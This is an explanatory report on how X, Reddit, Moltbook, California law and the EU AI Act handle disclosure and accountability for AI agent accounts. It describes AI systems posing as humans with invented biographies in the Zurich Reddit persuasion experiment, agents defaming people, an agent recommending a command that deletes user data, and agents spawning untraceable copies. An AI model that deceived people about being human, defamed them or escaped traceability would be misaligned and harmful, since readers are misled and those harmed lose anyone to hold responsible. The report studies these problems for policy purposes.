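Truth Terminal's followers can find out who runs it because its operator, Andy Ayrey, gives interviews, but X's developer rules require every automated account to name whoever runs it. X, Reddit and Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, all changed their rules for automated accounts in 2026. These rules are contracts rather than laws. A platform can enforce them by hiding a post or closing an account, which is much quicker than a lawsuit, but it can't order anyone to pay damages.

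### When an agent may reply on X

X's *Automation rules* (2026), last updated in April, begin with the account holder's responsibility: "You are ultimately responsible for the actions taken with your account". This includes the actions of any application connected to the account, so someone who lets an outside company's agent post for them is still responsible to X for what it posts. If the agent breaks the rules, X may hide the account's posts from search results or suspend the account.

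X is stricter about replies than about ordinary posts. A program may post weather data or jokes on its own account without asking anybody, but an automated reply has to meet four conditions:

- *Invitation.* The recipient has asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, for example by mentioning the account or replying to one of its posts. Following the account is not enough.
- *A way out.* The recipient can easily opt out of further replies, and the operator promptly respects this.
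- *One reply.* The program sends only one automated reply per interaction.
- *The right place.* The reply answers the recipient's original post.

If someone posts on X that they need a new bicycle, a bicycle shop's agent isn't allowed to find the post by searching for "bicycle" and recommend the shop. If the same person asks the shop's account what a bicycle costs, the agent may give one answer per interaction. X doesn't define "interaction", but a second question to the account presumably allows a second answer.

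If a language model writes the replies, the operator also needs "prior written and explicit approval from X". The rules give no criteria for approval. An operator without approval is in breach even if they meet all the other conditions.

The four conditions protect the person who receives a reply much better than the person it is about. If a follower asks the shop's agent whether a rival is honest, the follower has invited the answer, so a reply that falsely accuses the rival of theft could meet all four conditions. The automation rules also ban harassment, publishing private information and misleading users, but they do not specifically ban false claims about other people.

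### Naming the operator

X's developer guidelines require the operator of an automated account to switch on an "Automated" label, state in the profile that the account is a bot and who runs it, and link the account to one that a human manages, so that people have somebody to contact. Even an approved AI account may not impersonate a human. These rules give readers more information than Weibo's "AI Agent" tag, which doesn't show who controls the replies.

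The weakness of X's label is that operators must apply it to their own accounts. X's *About automated account labels* describes it as a way for automated accounts to identify themselves, and an operator with something to hide won't use it. The human-managed account named in the label may also have a made-up name. "Bot by @bluefox77" satisfies the guidelines' wording, but an injured person couldn't learn from it whom to sue.

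In August 2026, X introduced a type of bot account that comes with a label. These accounts are for X Chat, the platform's messaging service, where a café's bot could take orders (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). According to X, such an account has no password and nobody can log in to it. A program controls it with a secret key, and the label "Automated by @owner" points to the account that owns the software. This is better than relying on operators to add the label, since they may forget or not want to. But the accounts are meant for people who message a business, who are less likely to be fooled than a stranger who comes across a public reply.

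Other agents write from their principal's ordinary account, as Meta's Muse did for Matt Robb on Facebook. On X, giving an app access to your account doesn't give it permission to act automatically. The app's maker must describe the types of automated action, get express consent to them, and ask again if the app's purpose or functions change substantially. Robb's "Allow Always" setting might have met X's standard, since he learned from it that Muse would answer Marketplace messages. But users can't tell from a description of the type of action what the agent will say.

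X's *Developer Policy* has a stricter rule, which says that a service that lets people post to X must first "Show exactly what will be published". Taken literally, this would require human review of every post that an agent writes for a user. X probably meant the rule for apps in which a person composes the post, because it also approves AI accounts that compose replies in real time, and these would no longer be automated if someone had to preview each reply. If X applied the rule to agents that use people's personal accounts, the agents could not send messages like "Yep I'm here!" before their users had seen them.

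### From a written rule to a technical block

Until February 2026, programs could post replies that broke X's rule on uninvited replies. On February 24, X changed its API to reject most such replies. According to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits*, a program can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts.

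The block doesn't apply to customers with Enterprise access. X suggested that companies consider upgrading if they need to reply without a mention, for instance to provide large-scale customer service. The April rules make no such exception, so an Enterprise customer can apparently send replies that those rules forbid.

The block also doesn't cover ordinary posts, so an agent that can't reply to a stranger can still publish an accusation against that stranger on its own account. The block wouldn't have kept Truth Terminal from discussing GOAT with the traders who tagged it either, because the API treats a tag as an invitation. A rule based on invitations works well against spam but does little when the person inviting the agent wants to make it say something harmful.

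Some operators avoid the API and have a program control X's website as a person would. X forbids this and may permanently suspend the account if it detects the program.

### The 42,000 accounts

In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Evidently the February block had not stopped people willing to break the rules. Bier said that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission", as quoted in The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). The April rules are less strict than this statement, since they allow approved AI accounts to reply with no human involved, as X's own bot, Grok, does.

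Most of the removed accounts had posted bland commentary about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotions from AI companies, according to Bier's posts in Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one. Bier said X now responded within 12 to 18 hours and had just blocked a method that relied on Grok.

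These operators are very different from a shop owner who forgets to apply for approval, but both run AI reply accounts without X's approval. Bier did not say how X distinguished chatbots from people, how many account holders appealed, or how many accounts it had removed by mistake. If 1% of the removals were mistakes, 420 people lost their accounts unfairly, and at 10% the number would be 4,200. Some mistakes seem likely, because a person who polishes replies with a chatbot can produce much the same text as a program that posts without human review.

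The only evidence in Search Engine Journal's report that X made a mistake is one user's post. X had flagged the user's account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after the user asked for a review. This shows that an appeal can succeed quickly, but one case can't establish the error rate, and it isn't clear whether that account was among the 42,000.

Outside researchers would find it hard to fill this gap. Under the Developer Policy, people who use the API may not publish research that tries to identify rule-breaking behaviour on X unless they have X's written permission. This would include research that uses the API to check whether X had removed the right accounts.

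### Reddit's label

Reddit announced its policy on March 25, 2026. Social Media Today reports that accounts using automation in permitted ways now carry an [App] label, and that chief executive Steve Huffman told users that when they see it, "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person". Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* describes two versions of the label. "Developer Platform App" marks programs built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or their developers have registered. The labels were due to appear on profiles from March 31.

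Reddit also labels automated accounts that it identifies on its own, so its system depends less on the operator's honesty than X's does. It encourages people to keep separate accounts for automated and personal posts. That makes sense, since a label on a shared account would wrongly describe the posts the owner wrote, and leaving it off would mislead readers about the automated ones.

The label describes the account, not how a particular text was written. Pasting a chatbot's comment into Reddit doesn't make a person's account an app. Reddit lets each community decide how much AI-written text to accept, and focuses on whether there is a person behind the account. Readers may therefore see the same words from a labelled agent and an unlabelled person, though the person at least had the chance to read them before posting.

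### Proof that a person is there

If an unlabelled account behaves like a program, Reddit may ask it to confirm that a person is behind it. Signs of such behaviour include automation by "web agents", programs that operate a website through a browser. Huffman said these checks would be rare. Reddit may restrict accounts that can't pass the check.

Reddit is considering three ways to check: passkeys, biometric checks and government ID checks. A passkey is a login credential stored on a phone or computer that its owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Outside companies would run the biometric and ID checks. Huffman promised that no system would reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their Reddit username and activity to the outside company.

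X has since adopted a similar check. According to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026), people whose accounts look automated have to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. X also planned to let them wave a hand at the camera instead.

Such a check proves that a human was present when the platform ran it, but not that this person wrote or has read the posts. An operator can touch a fingerprint sensor in the morning and let an agent post for the rest of the day. The person who touches the sensor may also be an employee or a friend who has no say in what the agent does. Reddit's check is designed so that Reddit never receives the person's name.

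MJ Rathbun's operator was a real person, so they would easily have passed a check that required waving a hand at a camera. Scott Shambaugh would still have had only a username to identify them by.

The checks still make it harder to run thousands of accounts at once, because somebody has to be available for each one. Reddit also has good reason not to collect names, since many people use it to discuss illnesses, debts or bad employers. Revealing everyone's identity to catch a few careless operators would do a lot of harm. Registering an app does more to establish who is answerable, because it gives Reddit a way to contact the developer. But developers who register voluntarily are probably not the ones victims will struggle to find.

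### Moltbook before and after Meta

On Moltbook, AI agents are supposed to write everything and humans only to read. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the site had about 1.6 million agents but only around 17,000 human owners, an average of 94 agents each. Reddit and X worry about machines posing as people, but Moltbook also has people posing as agents, and readers had no way to tell whether a person or an agent had written a post.

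Moltbook's first terms consisted of five rules. According to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, agents were responsible for the content they posted under these rules, and their human owners were expected to monitor and manage them. DigitalToday also reports that the AI was responsible for the content. It is unclear what this could have meant in practice, since a program has no money and nobody can sue it.

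Meta announced on March 10 that it was buying Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). New terms followed within days, stating that agents have no "legal eligibility" and that users are "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* adds that this responsibility applies whether the agents act "autonomously or otherwise". The terms also set a minimum age of 13 and warn users not to rely on what agents write.

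This changed less than the complete reversal in wording suggests. Under the old terms, somebody whom an agent defamed could already have sued its owner under ordinary law, because a website's terms can't make a program legally liable. The old wording might have misled owners about their legal position, which the new wording describes better, except for the word "solely".

X changed its terms on October 9, 2026. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) summarises the new clause as making users responsible for their use of the service, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, an archive record, shows that the October terms were still in place on November 17. It also quotes an earlier version that already made users responsible for anything they posted, including outputs they obtained through the service. The word "features"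 suggests that the new clause mainly covers agents that X supplies, since the automation rules already cover outside applications.

### What a responsibility clause can do

Suppose a developer named Lena gives away a calendar program and runs an agent that answers questions about it. The agent falsely claims on Moltbook that a competing program contains stolen code. Tom, who wrote that program, doesn't use Moltbook and hears about the post from a customer.

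Between Lena and Meta, the clause has real effects:

- Meta can remove the agent without having to show that Lena intended the accusation or knew about it.
- If Lena loses business because of her agent's post, she will find it hard to make Meta pay, since she agreed that the agent was her responsibility.
- If Tom sues Meta and wins, Meta can argue that Lena should cover the cost. The clause supports that argument, but an *indemnity*, an explicit promise to repay such losses, would support it much better.

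Consumer law may limit these effects, particularly in Europe. X acknowledges in its October notice that its choice of Irish law doesn't remove protections that people can't waive under the law of the country where they live.

None of these terms bind Tom, because a contract can only take rights away from people who agreed to it. He keeps any legal claim he has against Meta or the company whose model wrote the accusation, and a court would decide for itself who caused his loss.

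Jake Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, so the airline's contract terms might have limited his claim if it had filed them. Tom, by contrast, has no contract with anyone involved.

The clause also isn't enough for Tom to win his case against Lena. He still has to prove defamation, including whatever fault the law requires. He probably can't enforce the clause, since courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant it to benefit people like him, and Meta wrote this one to protect itself. The clause could still help him as evidence, because it would be awkward for Lena to tell a judge that she had considered the agent independent after agreeing to answer for everything it did. But it wouldn't show that she had been careless about this particular post.

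*A social network for AI agents*, by the law firm AMLEGALS, warns owners more bluntly that if their agent smears a competitor on Moltbook, "you are the principal", and that under agency law it makes no difference that the bot did it. This is sensible practical advice for Lena, but the legal reasoning is too quick, because a program can't be an agent in the legal sense, and Tom would more likely argue that the post was Lena's own publication or that she was negligent in letting it go out unread.

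In the United States, Meta may not need the clause to defend itself against Tom, because Section 230 protects a platform even against people who never accepted its terms. As with Grok, that protection is doubtful when the platform also supplied the agent. If Lena's agent were a Meta product like Muse, a clause in her contract would not protect Meta against Tom. The same applies to X and its "features that perform autonomous actions". A company has most to gain from making users solely responsible when it supplies the agent, but that is also when doing so is least fair to them, because they can't see how the agent works or change it.

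### Lena's agent on three platforms

Lena's agent, which accused Tom of theft, normally uses the manual to answer questions about the calendar program. No human reviews its answers.

To run the agent on X, Lena has to apply for approval. She then sets up a separate account, switches on the "Automated" label, writes "Bot by @lena" in the profile and links the account to her own. OpenCX, which sells AI customer service software, gives its customers much the same checklist and records who confirmed it and when. That record could matter in a dispute because it names a person who took responsibility for the set-up before anything went wrong.

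On Reddit, she registers the agent as an app, preferably on an account of its own, and checks what each community thinks of AI-written answers. Readers will see from the label that it is an app, but not whose it is. If she ran it from her personal account through a browser instead, Reddit might ask her to confirm that she was human. She could do so truthfully within seconds, and readers would still not know that a program had written the answers.

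On Moltbook, she signs up with an X account and accepts sole responsibility. Here the agent mostly answers other people's agents.

| What happens | X | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks the agent how to install the program | It may answer once | It may answer under an [App] label, if the community accepts AI-written text | It may answer, usually to another agent |
| A user complains about the program without addressing the agent | The API blocks a reply unless Lena has Enterprise access, and the written rules forbid it in any case | Depends mainly on the community and on Reddit's rules against spam | Joining other agents' conversations is what the site is for |
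| A reader wants to know who runs the agent | The profile should name Lena or her account | The label shows only that it is an app | The agent's profile shows the name and handle of Lena's X account as its owner |

Suppose a user asks how to free up disk space, and the agent recommends a command that deletes the user's calendar. Lena has still followed every rule. On X, the user asked for the reply, received only one and could see that a bot had sent it. X might suspend the account, but that would not restore the calendar. The user would have to claim against Lena for negligence and show that she owed a duty of care to someone who used her free software, which is harder than it was for Moffatt as a paying passenger. The user could at least identify Lena from the label and the link to her account. Lena could also point to X's approval as a sign of care, although nothing in X's rules indicates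 that it tests whether an agent's answers are correct.

On Reddit, the user's claim would be much the same, but finding Lena could take longer. If she didn't respond to a message, the user might need a court order to get her contact details from Reddit.

On Moltbook, the question may come from another person's agent, which could read the answer and run the command on its owner's computer before any human had seen either message. The owner had agreed with Moltbook not to rely on what agents write. That agreement doesn't protect Lena directly, since it is with Moltbook, but she could reasonably use it to argue that the owner should not have let a program act on a stranger's advice without checking. The owner could answer that Lena had put her agent there to give advice about her own software, and had accepted responsibility for what it did. A court might well divide the loss between them, because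 each let a program act unsupervised.

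## Disclosure laws in California and the European Union, tested on a Reddit experiment

Lena had to label her calendar agent because her contracts with X and Reddit required it. California and the European Union require some disclosure by law, so a public authority can act even when a platform does nothing. But both laws have gaps. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on Reddit without telling them. California's law would not have applied to the researchers, and the European rules probably wouldn't apply if somebody repeated the experiment today.

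### Four months on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with several million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Anyone can count the deltas, which makes the community an unusually convenient place to measure persuasion. Its rules forbid undisclosed AI-written comments.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. They later gave the moderators a list of 13 accounts. The experiment compared three ways of producing a reply:

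- *Generic.* The model saw only the post it was answering.
- *Personalised.* The model also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's earlier posts.
- *Community-aligned.* The researchers further trained a model on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' unpublished draft, reports that personalised replies earned a delta about 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. Using information about the poster therefore made almost no difference.

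The comparison with humans is less reliable than the one between the three kinds of reply. The human figure comes from ordinary comments, many presumably written in a hurry, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to a human or a machine. The models' comments also included invented experiences. Different comments claimed to come from a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. A claim of personal experience may persuade people who would otherwise reject the argument, so the results don't show how persuasive the comments would have been without the deception.

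The researchers told the moderators that they had written none of the comments but had read each one to make sure it wasn't harmful. The false biographies passed this review. In one prompt, the researchers also told the model, falsely, that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after they had finished collecting data. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators complained to the university and made the experiment public on April 26, 2025. They objected in particular that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics commission, which had assessed a different plan.

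The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the publicity, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews of such studies. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands.

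Lee did not say which laws he had in mind. A law against secret bots seems the obvious candidate, and California has had one since 2019.

### What California's bot law forbids

California's disclosure law took effect on July 1, 2019, and Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. It applies only to a "bot", which *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. This definition leaves out some agents, such as Meta's Muse when it answered a buyer from Matt Robb's Facebook account. Robb had used the account himself for years, so most of its activity was the result of a person.

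California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot only when three conditions are met. The user must intend to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity. They must do so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication. They must also intend that deception to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the section.

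Suppose the bicycle shop runs an unlabelled account that poses as a human employee. If the account correctly tells a customer that a helmet costs $40, the shop has hidden that the account is automated but has not deceived anyone about the content, so it seems to have done nothing the law forbids. If the account writes "I've worn this helmet for three years and love it", the content is false and the purpose is a sale. Even then, a prosecutor has to show that the shop's owner meant to deceive, and an owner who never reads the replies can say they didn't know about the claim. The law was a reasonable response to the bots of 2018, which mostly repeated what somebody had written for them, but it works much less well for an agent that generates false claims itself.

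In the Zurich experiment, most of the conditions were probably present:

| Condition | The experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An automated account whose posts are not the result of a person | Models wrote every comment, but a researcher read each one first | Arguable |
| Communication with a person in California | The community is open to the whole world | Very likely, but a prosecutor would have to identify someone |
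| Intent to mislead about the artificial identity | The researchers hid it on purpose, because the study depended on it | Met |
| Purpose of knowingly deceiving people about the content | Invented biographies passed the researchers' review | Probably met |
| Aim of encouraging a sale or influencing a vote | The researchers wanted to measure persuasion | Not met |

The last condition is decisive because changing someone's opinion of Black Lives Matter is not the same as trying to influence a vote, even though the experiment touched on politics and began in the month of a US presidential election. The university's status would not have protected it, because the law's definition of a "person" includes governments and their agencies, as a California Assembly committee analysis shows.

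Even a clear breach might have had few consequences. The bot law names no enforcer and sets no penalty. In practice, California's attorney general and local prosecutors would have to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice and seek up to $2,500 for each violation. A university experiment is hardly a business practice. Private individuals can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property, and the people who awarded the deltas lost no money.

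### A failed amendment and a new law for large companies

In 2025 two members of the California Assembly tried to broaden the law with a bill, AB 410. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), it would have required bots to disclose that they are bots before interacting with anyone, answer questions about their identity truthfully and not pass themselves off as human. The bill would have come much closer to covering the Zurich experiment, because these duties did not depend on a sale or a vote. Each breach would have carried a $1,000 penalty, according to AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 410* (2025) warned that the new penalty could bring more cases and significant costs for the courts.

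The same committee held the bill back on August 29, 2025, as LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records, and it went no further. A 2026 copy of California's *Business and Professions Code § 17941* (2018) lists only the original enactment, so the prohibition appears unchanged since 2018.

California passed a separate law on September 28, 2026. Its text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would be misled, the business must disclose the chatbot. Public prosecutors enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Under California's usual timetable, it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

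AB 1609 drops the intent requirement for the businesses it covers, which makes it far easier to enforce. But it doesn't cover a university, a hobbyist, a political campaign or the bicycle shop, which is too small.

### What Article 50 requires, and what is in force

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive. It places one duty on the company that provides an AI system and another on whoever uses it, whom the act calls the *deployer*. What this report calls an operator is usually a deployer, and can also be a provider if it built the system.

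Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. A few weeks earlier, the Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the disclosure duties almost unchanged. It rewrote only the paragraph of Article 50 about voluntary codes of practice, and gave providers of generative systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output in a form that software can detect. That grace period has ended, so all of Article 50 now applies.

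The European Union's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* require providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat it as obvious only when there is almost no doubt. They list bots on social networks among the systems covered, and count a single exchange as an interaction even if the machine started it. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough.

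If Robb and his buyer had both lived in the European Union and the sale had taken place after August 2, Meta, as Muse's provider, would have had to build Muse so that the buyer learned a machine was answering. The duty rests on the provider, which can change the design, so it would apply even though Robb never thought about how his messages looked.

*The deployer's duty.* Whoever uses AI to write text that informs the public "on matters of public interest" must label it. According to the guidelines, the duty covers facts and opinions on subjects such as politics, public health and consumer safety if a fairly large and open group of people can read them. The bicycle shop could leave a description of a new saddle unlabelled, but it might need to label a post about whether a type of brake is dangerous.

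The deployer can leave out the label if two conditions are met. Someone must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, says only that reviewed text needs no label, which could mislead a reader who stops there. The guidelines also require the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and check the facts. Correcting the spelling or approving the text at a glance doesn't count. An employee who approves several hundred drafts a day would struggle to meet this standard.

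The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50 means. The European Commission approved their content in July, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. That has apparently happened, since the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a page last updated on November 5, offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

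Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest platforms. It would deal with Muse and Grok, while a national authority would deal with the shop's agent. Anyone may complain to an authority, but complainants do not receive the fine.

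### Applying Article 50 to the experiment

Article 50 did not yet apply when the researchers posted their comments, and it doesn't require anyone to label older text. Suppose, then, that a team in Zurich ran the same experiment in December 2026.

Switzerland is outside the Union, but that alone would not exempt the team. The guidelines treat a deployer in another country as covered if it foresees that people in the Union will see the output. One of their examples is posting deepfakes on the globally accessible internet. Reddit has many European users, so the team could hardly claim that such readers were unforeseeable.

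The provider's duty is harder to apply. The team would probably count as a provider, because it built its own system from existing models and put it to use. But the duty covers only direct interaction, and the guidelines exclude AI-written replies that humans have properly reviewed and sent "as the main interlocutors". The team could say that a researcher had read every comment. The moderators could answer that the researchers wrote nothing and that the poster was really arguing with a model. The guidelines don't settle the point, but the moderators seem to have the better argument, since a researcher who only screens comments for harm hardly takes part in the conversation.

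The deployer's duty fits the experiment better. Comments about race, religion and health care deal with matters of public interest, and anyone can read them. The guidelines count communicating opinions as informing the public, which answers the objection that the replies were meant only to persuade one poster. The team's review would not have excused it from labelling the comments, because nobody checked the facts and the accounts named no one with editorial responsibility. A fact-check would have stopped the comments written as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, since neither person existed.

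None of this would apply if the team could rely on the act's research exclusion, which covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In the guidelines' example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI's voice from a human's don't have to reveal the AI. The exclusion depends on why somebody built and used the system. The Zurich team built its system for an experiment and had no other use for it, so the exclusion would probably cover its comments too. A lawyer for the moderators could argue that the comments also worked as ordinary public debate, since thousands of bystanders could read them and take them seriously, but how readers understood the comments doesn't affect whether the exclusion applies.

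A lobbying group that used the same software to post the same comments in support of a policy would not qualify for this exclusion and would have to label them, even though the comments would deceive readers in the same way in both cases.

Some questions about deception are impossible to study if the participants know the answer, which is a reason to treat research differently. The act leaves it to research ethics and data protection law to prevent abuse. In Zurich, the ethics review did little to restrain the researchers. Data protection might have been a more serious obstacle, because European law gives special protection to information about people's ethnicity and political opinions, which the personalised replies relied on.

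Under a second exclusion, which matters more for ordinary agents, a private individual who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no duties as a deployer. The guidelines apply this even to someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. An unpaid hobbyist whose agent argues about politics would therefore not have to label its posts, although the agent's provider would still have to design it to identify itself as AI. That requirement helps little when the hobbyist assembled the agent from open-source parts. Article 50 still covers open-source systems, but the act exempts many of their individual components, so the hobbyist may be the only provider.

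An agent can also influence a discussion without writing anything. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, written before the guidelines, points out that people could mistake an agent's likes and shares for genuine human opinion, and that it was unclear whether such actions needed a label. Under the guidelines, an interaction can consist of actions but must be a two-way exchange, which a like hardly provides. If the Zurich accounts had done nothing but upvote one side of each argument, Article 50 might not have applied even without the research exclusion.

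### Anonymous speakers and compulsory labels

The main objection to requiring every bot to carry a label comes from people who defend anonymous speech, and it directly influenced California's law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposed an early version of the bill that would have covered bots in general and made platforms act on reports of suspected bots. The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it.

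American law protects anonymity in political debate quite strongly. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* that the fine violated her freedom of speech, since people may have good reasons, including fear of retaliation, not to sign what they write.

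A label that reads "automated" doesn't reveal anyone's name, but enforcing it can threaten the anonymous speech that McIntyre protects. An authority or platform has to find out which unlabelled accounts are bots, and it will sometimes suspect a human. Suppose a platform has a million human accounts and 10,000 secret bots, and its detector catches 90% of the bots while wrongly flagging only 1% of the humans. It will flag 9,000 bots and 10,000 humans, so more than half of the flagged accounts belong to people, who have to prove that they are human to keep posting. Someone who writes under a pseudonym about an abusive employer may prefer to stop writing. People can also report an opponent as a bot just to put them through this.

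People also speak through bots. An artist may write a program that posts absurd government announcements, and a label on every post could spoil the joke. Some people use a model to translate their words, or to disguise their writing style so that an employer can't recognise them. A rule against unlabelled AI text would affect them even though they decide what to say.

Much of this has good answers. A law can require the authority to prove that an account is automated, so that no one has to prove the opposite. It can also apply only to operators who know that they run a bot, so a human who writes every post has nothing to disclose. A platform that needs to check can confirm that a person is present without learning who they are, as Reddit's system is meant to do. Courts in the United States have long accepted that businesses can be required to include plain facts in their advertising, so a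 label on a shop's agent raises fewer problems than one on a political account.

Secret bots also harm anonymous speakers. People discuss rape and abuse on Reddit under pseudonyms because they can't do so under their own names. They have no way to prove their stories, so they depend on strangers to believe them. Once readers know that a program has posed as a rape victim, they have a reason to doubt the next person who describes being raped. Labelling the program's posts as automated would have protected that person's credibility without revealing anything about them.

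These replies justify requiring a label better than enforcing it aggressively. A duty that most honest operators follow, with penalties for those an authority can prove broke it, does little harm to anonymous speakers, but suspending every account with a suspicious writing style could harm them a great deal, whatever the law says. California avoided the problem by making its prohibition so narrow that it rarely applies. The European Union partly avoided it by exempting private individuals, which protects pseudonymous writers but also their bots.

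### Saying that a machine writes, and saying for whom

Labelling a comment as AI-written doesn't tell readers who is behind it. If each of the Zurich comments had ended with "written by AI", the posters could have decided how much to trust the story about the foreign hospital. They still wouldn't have known that a university had chosen the topic, guessed their political views and counted the deltas they awarded. The moderators knew where to complain only because the researchers came forward.

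Robb's buyer knew who was behind the messages but not that a machine was answering. Readers of MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh knew that an AI agent had published it but not who ran the agent. A label disclosing the AI would have solved the buyer's problem, but Shambaugh already knew that an AI agent was involved and still had nobody to hold responsible.

An operator complies with California's bot law by disclosing that an account is a bot, even if they conceal who is paying for it. A candidate's supporters could therefore run a hundred accounts named "AI voter guide" without breaching that law, though election law might require them to identify a sponsor.

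The European position is less clear. The European Commission's guidelines state that AI agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", partly for the sake of accountability. Riedl and Desai similarly argued that developers should train agents to name their principal. But Article 50 itself mentions only that people are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines' later section on what a notice must contain also mentions only the system's artificial nature. A provider whose agent discloses that it is a machine but doesn't name its principal could therefore argue that it has complied with the act. It would have a good chance of winning, because a court may not find a duty in the law merely because the Commission's guidelines describe one.

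The exception for reviewed text produces an odd result. To use it, a publisher needs somebody with editorial responsibility, and under the guidelines that person's identity and contact details, or those of the relevant office, should be public. A publisher who labels the text instead doesn't need any of this. Either a label or a named editor helps a reader judge how far to trust the text, but a named editor is far more useful to somebody the text defames.

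Requiring an agent to name its principal also restricts free speech more than requiring the label does. Ohio demanded McIntyre's name, and a rule that every political agent must name its principal would demand much the same from anyone who now speaks through a program. This objection is serious when the principal is a dissident or a whistleblower, but weak when it is a business, which can hardly sell to the public while keeping its identity secret. The European Union already applies this distinction without mentioning AI. Its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires a commercial message online to make clear on whose behalf it appears. The bicycle shop's agent therefore has to identify the shop when it advertises a helmet, but the directive would not have required MJ Rathbun's operator to give a name.

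## Proposals to tie every agent to an answerable person

Requiring an agent to name its principal helps only if somebody can check the name. In its developer rules, X already asks operators to identify themselves in the profile, but an operator can make up a name. Researchers have therefore proposed technical and legal ways to connect an agent's acts to a person with a verified identity.

### Which AI did it, and for whom

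Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that no liability rule can work until it is known which AI acted and which human was behind it. In their example, set in 2030, a homeowner lets an AI app speed up the internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source models to examine nearby routers. Those models consult a mapping service that has its own AIs, then report back to the other AIs. Three months later, the FBI tells the homeowner that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody admits to running the agent named in the logs, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

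A public reply could have an equally complicated history. The bicycle shop's agent might use one sub-agent to look up a rival, a second to summarise the results and a third to write the reply, with the second built on a different company's model. If the summary wrongly says that the rival sells stolen bicycles, the reply will probably repeat it. By the time the rival complains, all three sub-agents may have shut down. Arbel and colleagues add that operators have little reason to make this history easier to trace, since anyone who uses an agent risks liability and would rather its acts were hard to trace.

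They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's act to a human, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thick identification is much harder because copies of a model may share one goal or compete with each other, and an operator can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left. For public speech, thin identification is mostly enough. The rival doesn't need to know which copy wrote the accusation if every copy can be traced to the shop.

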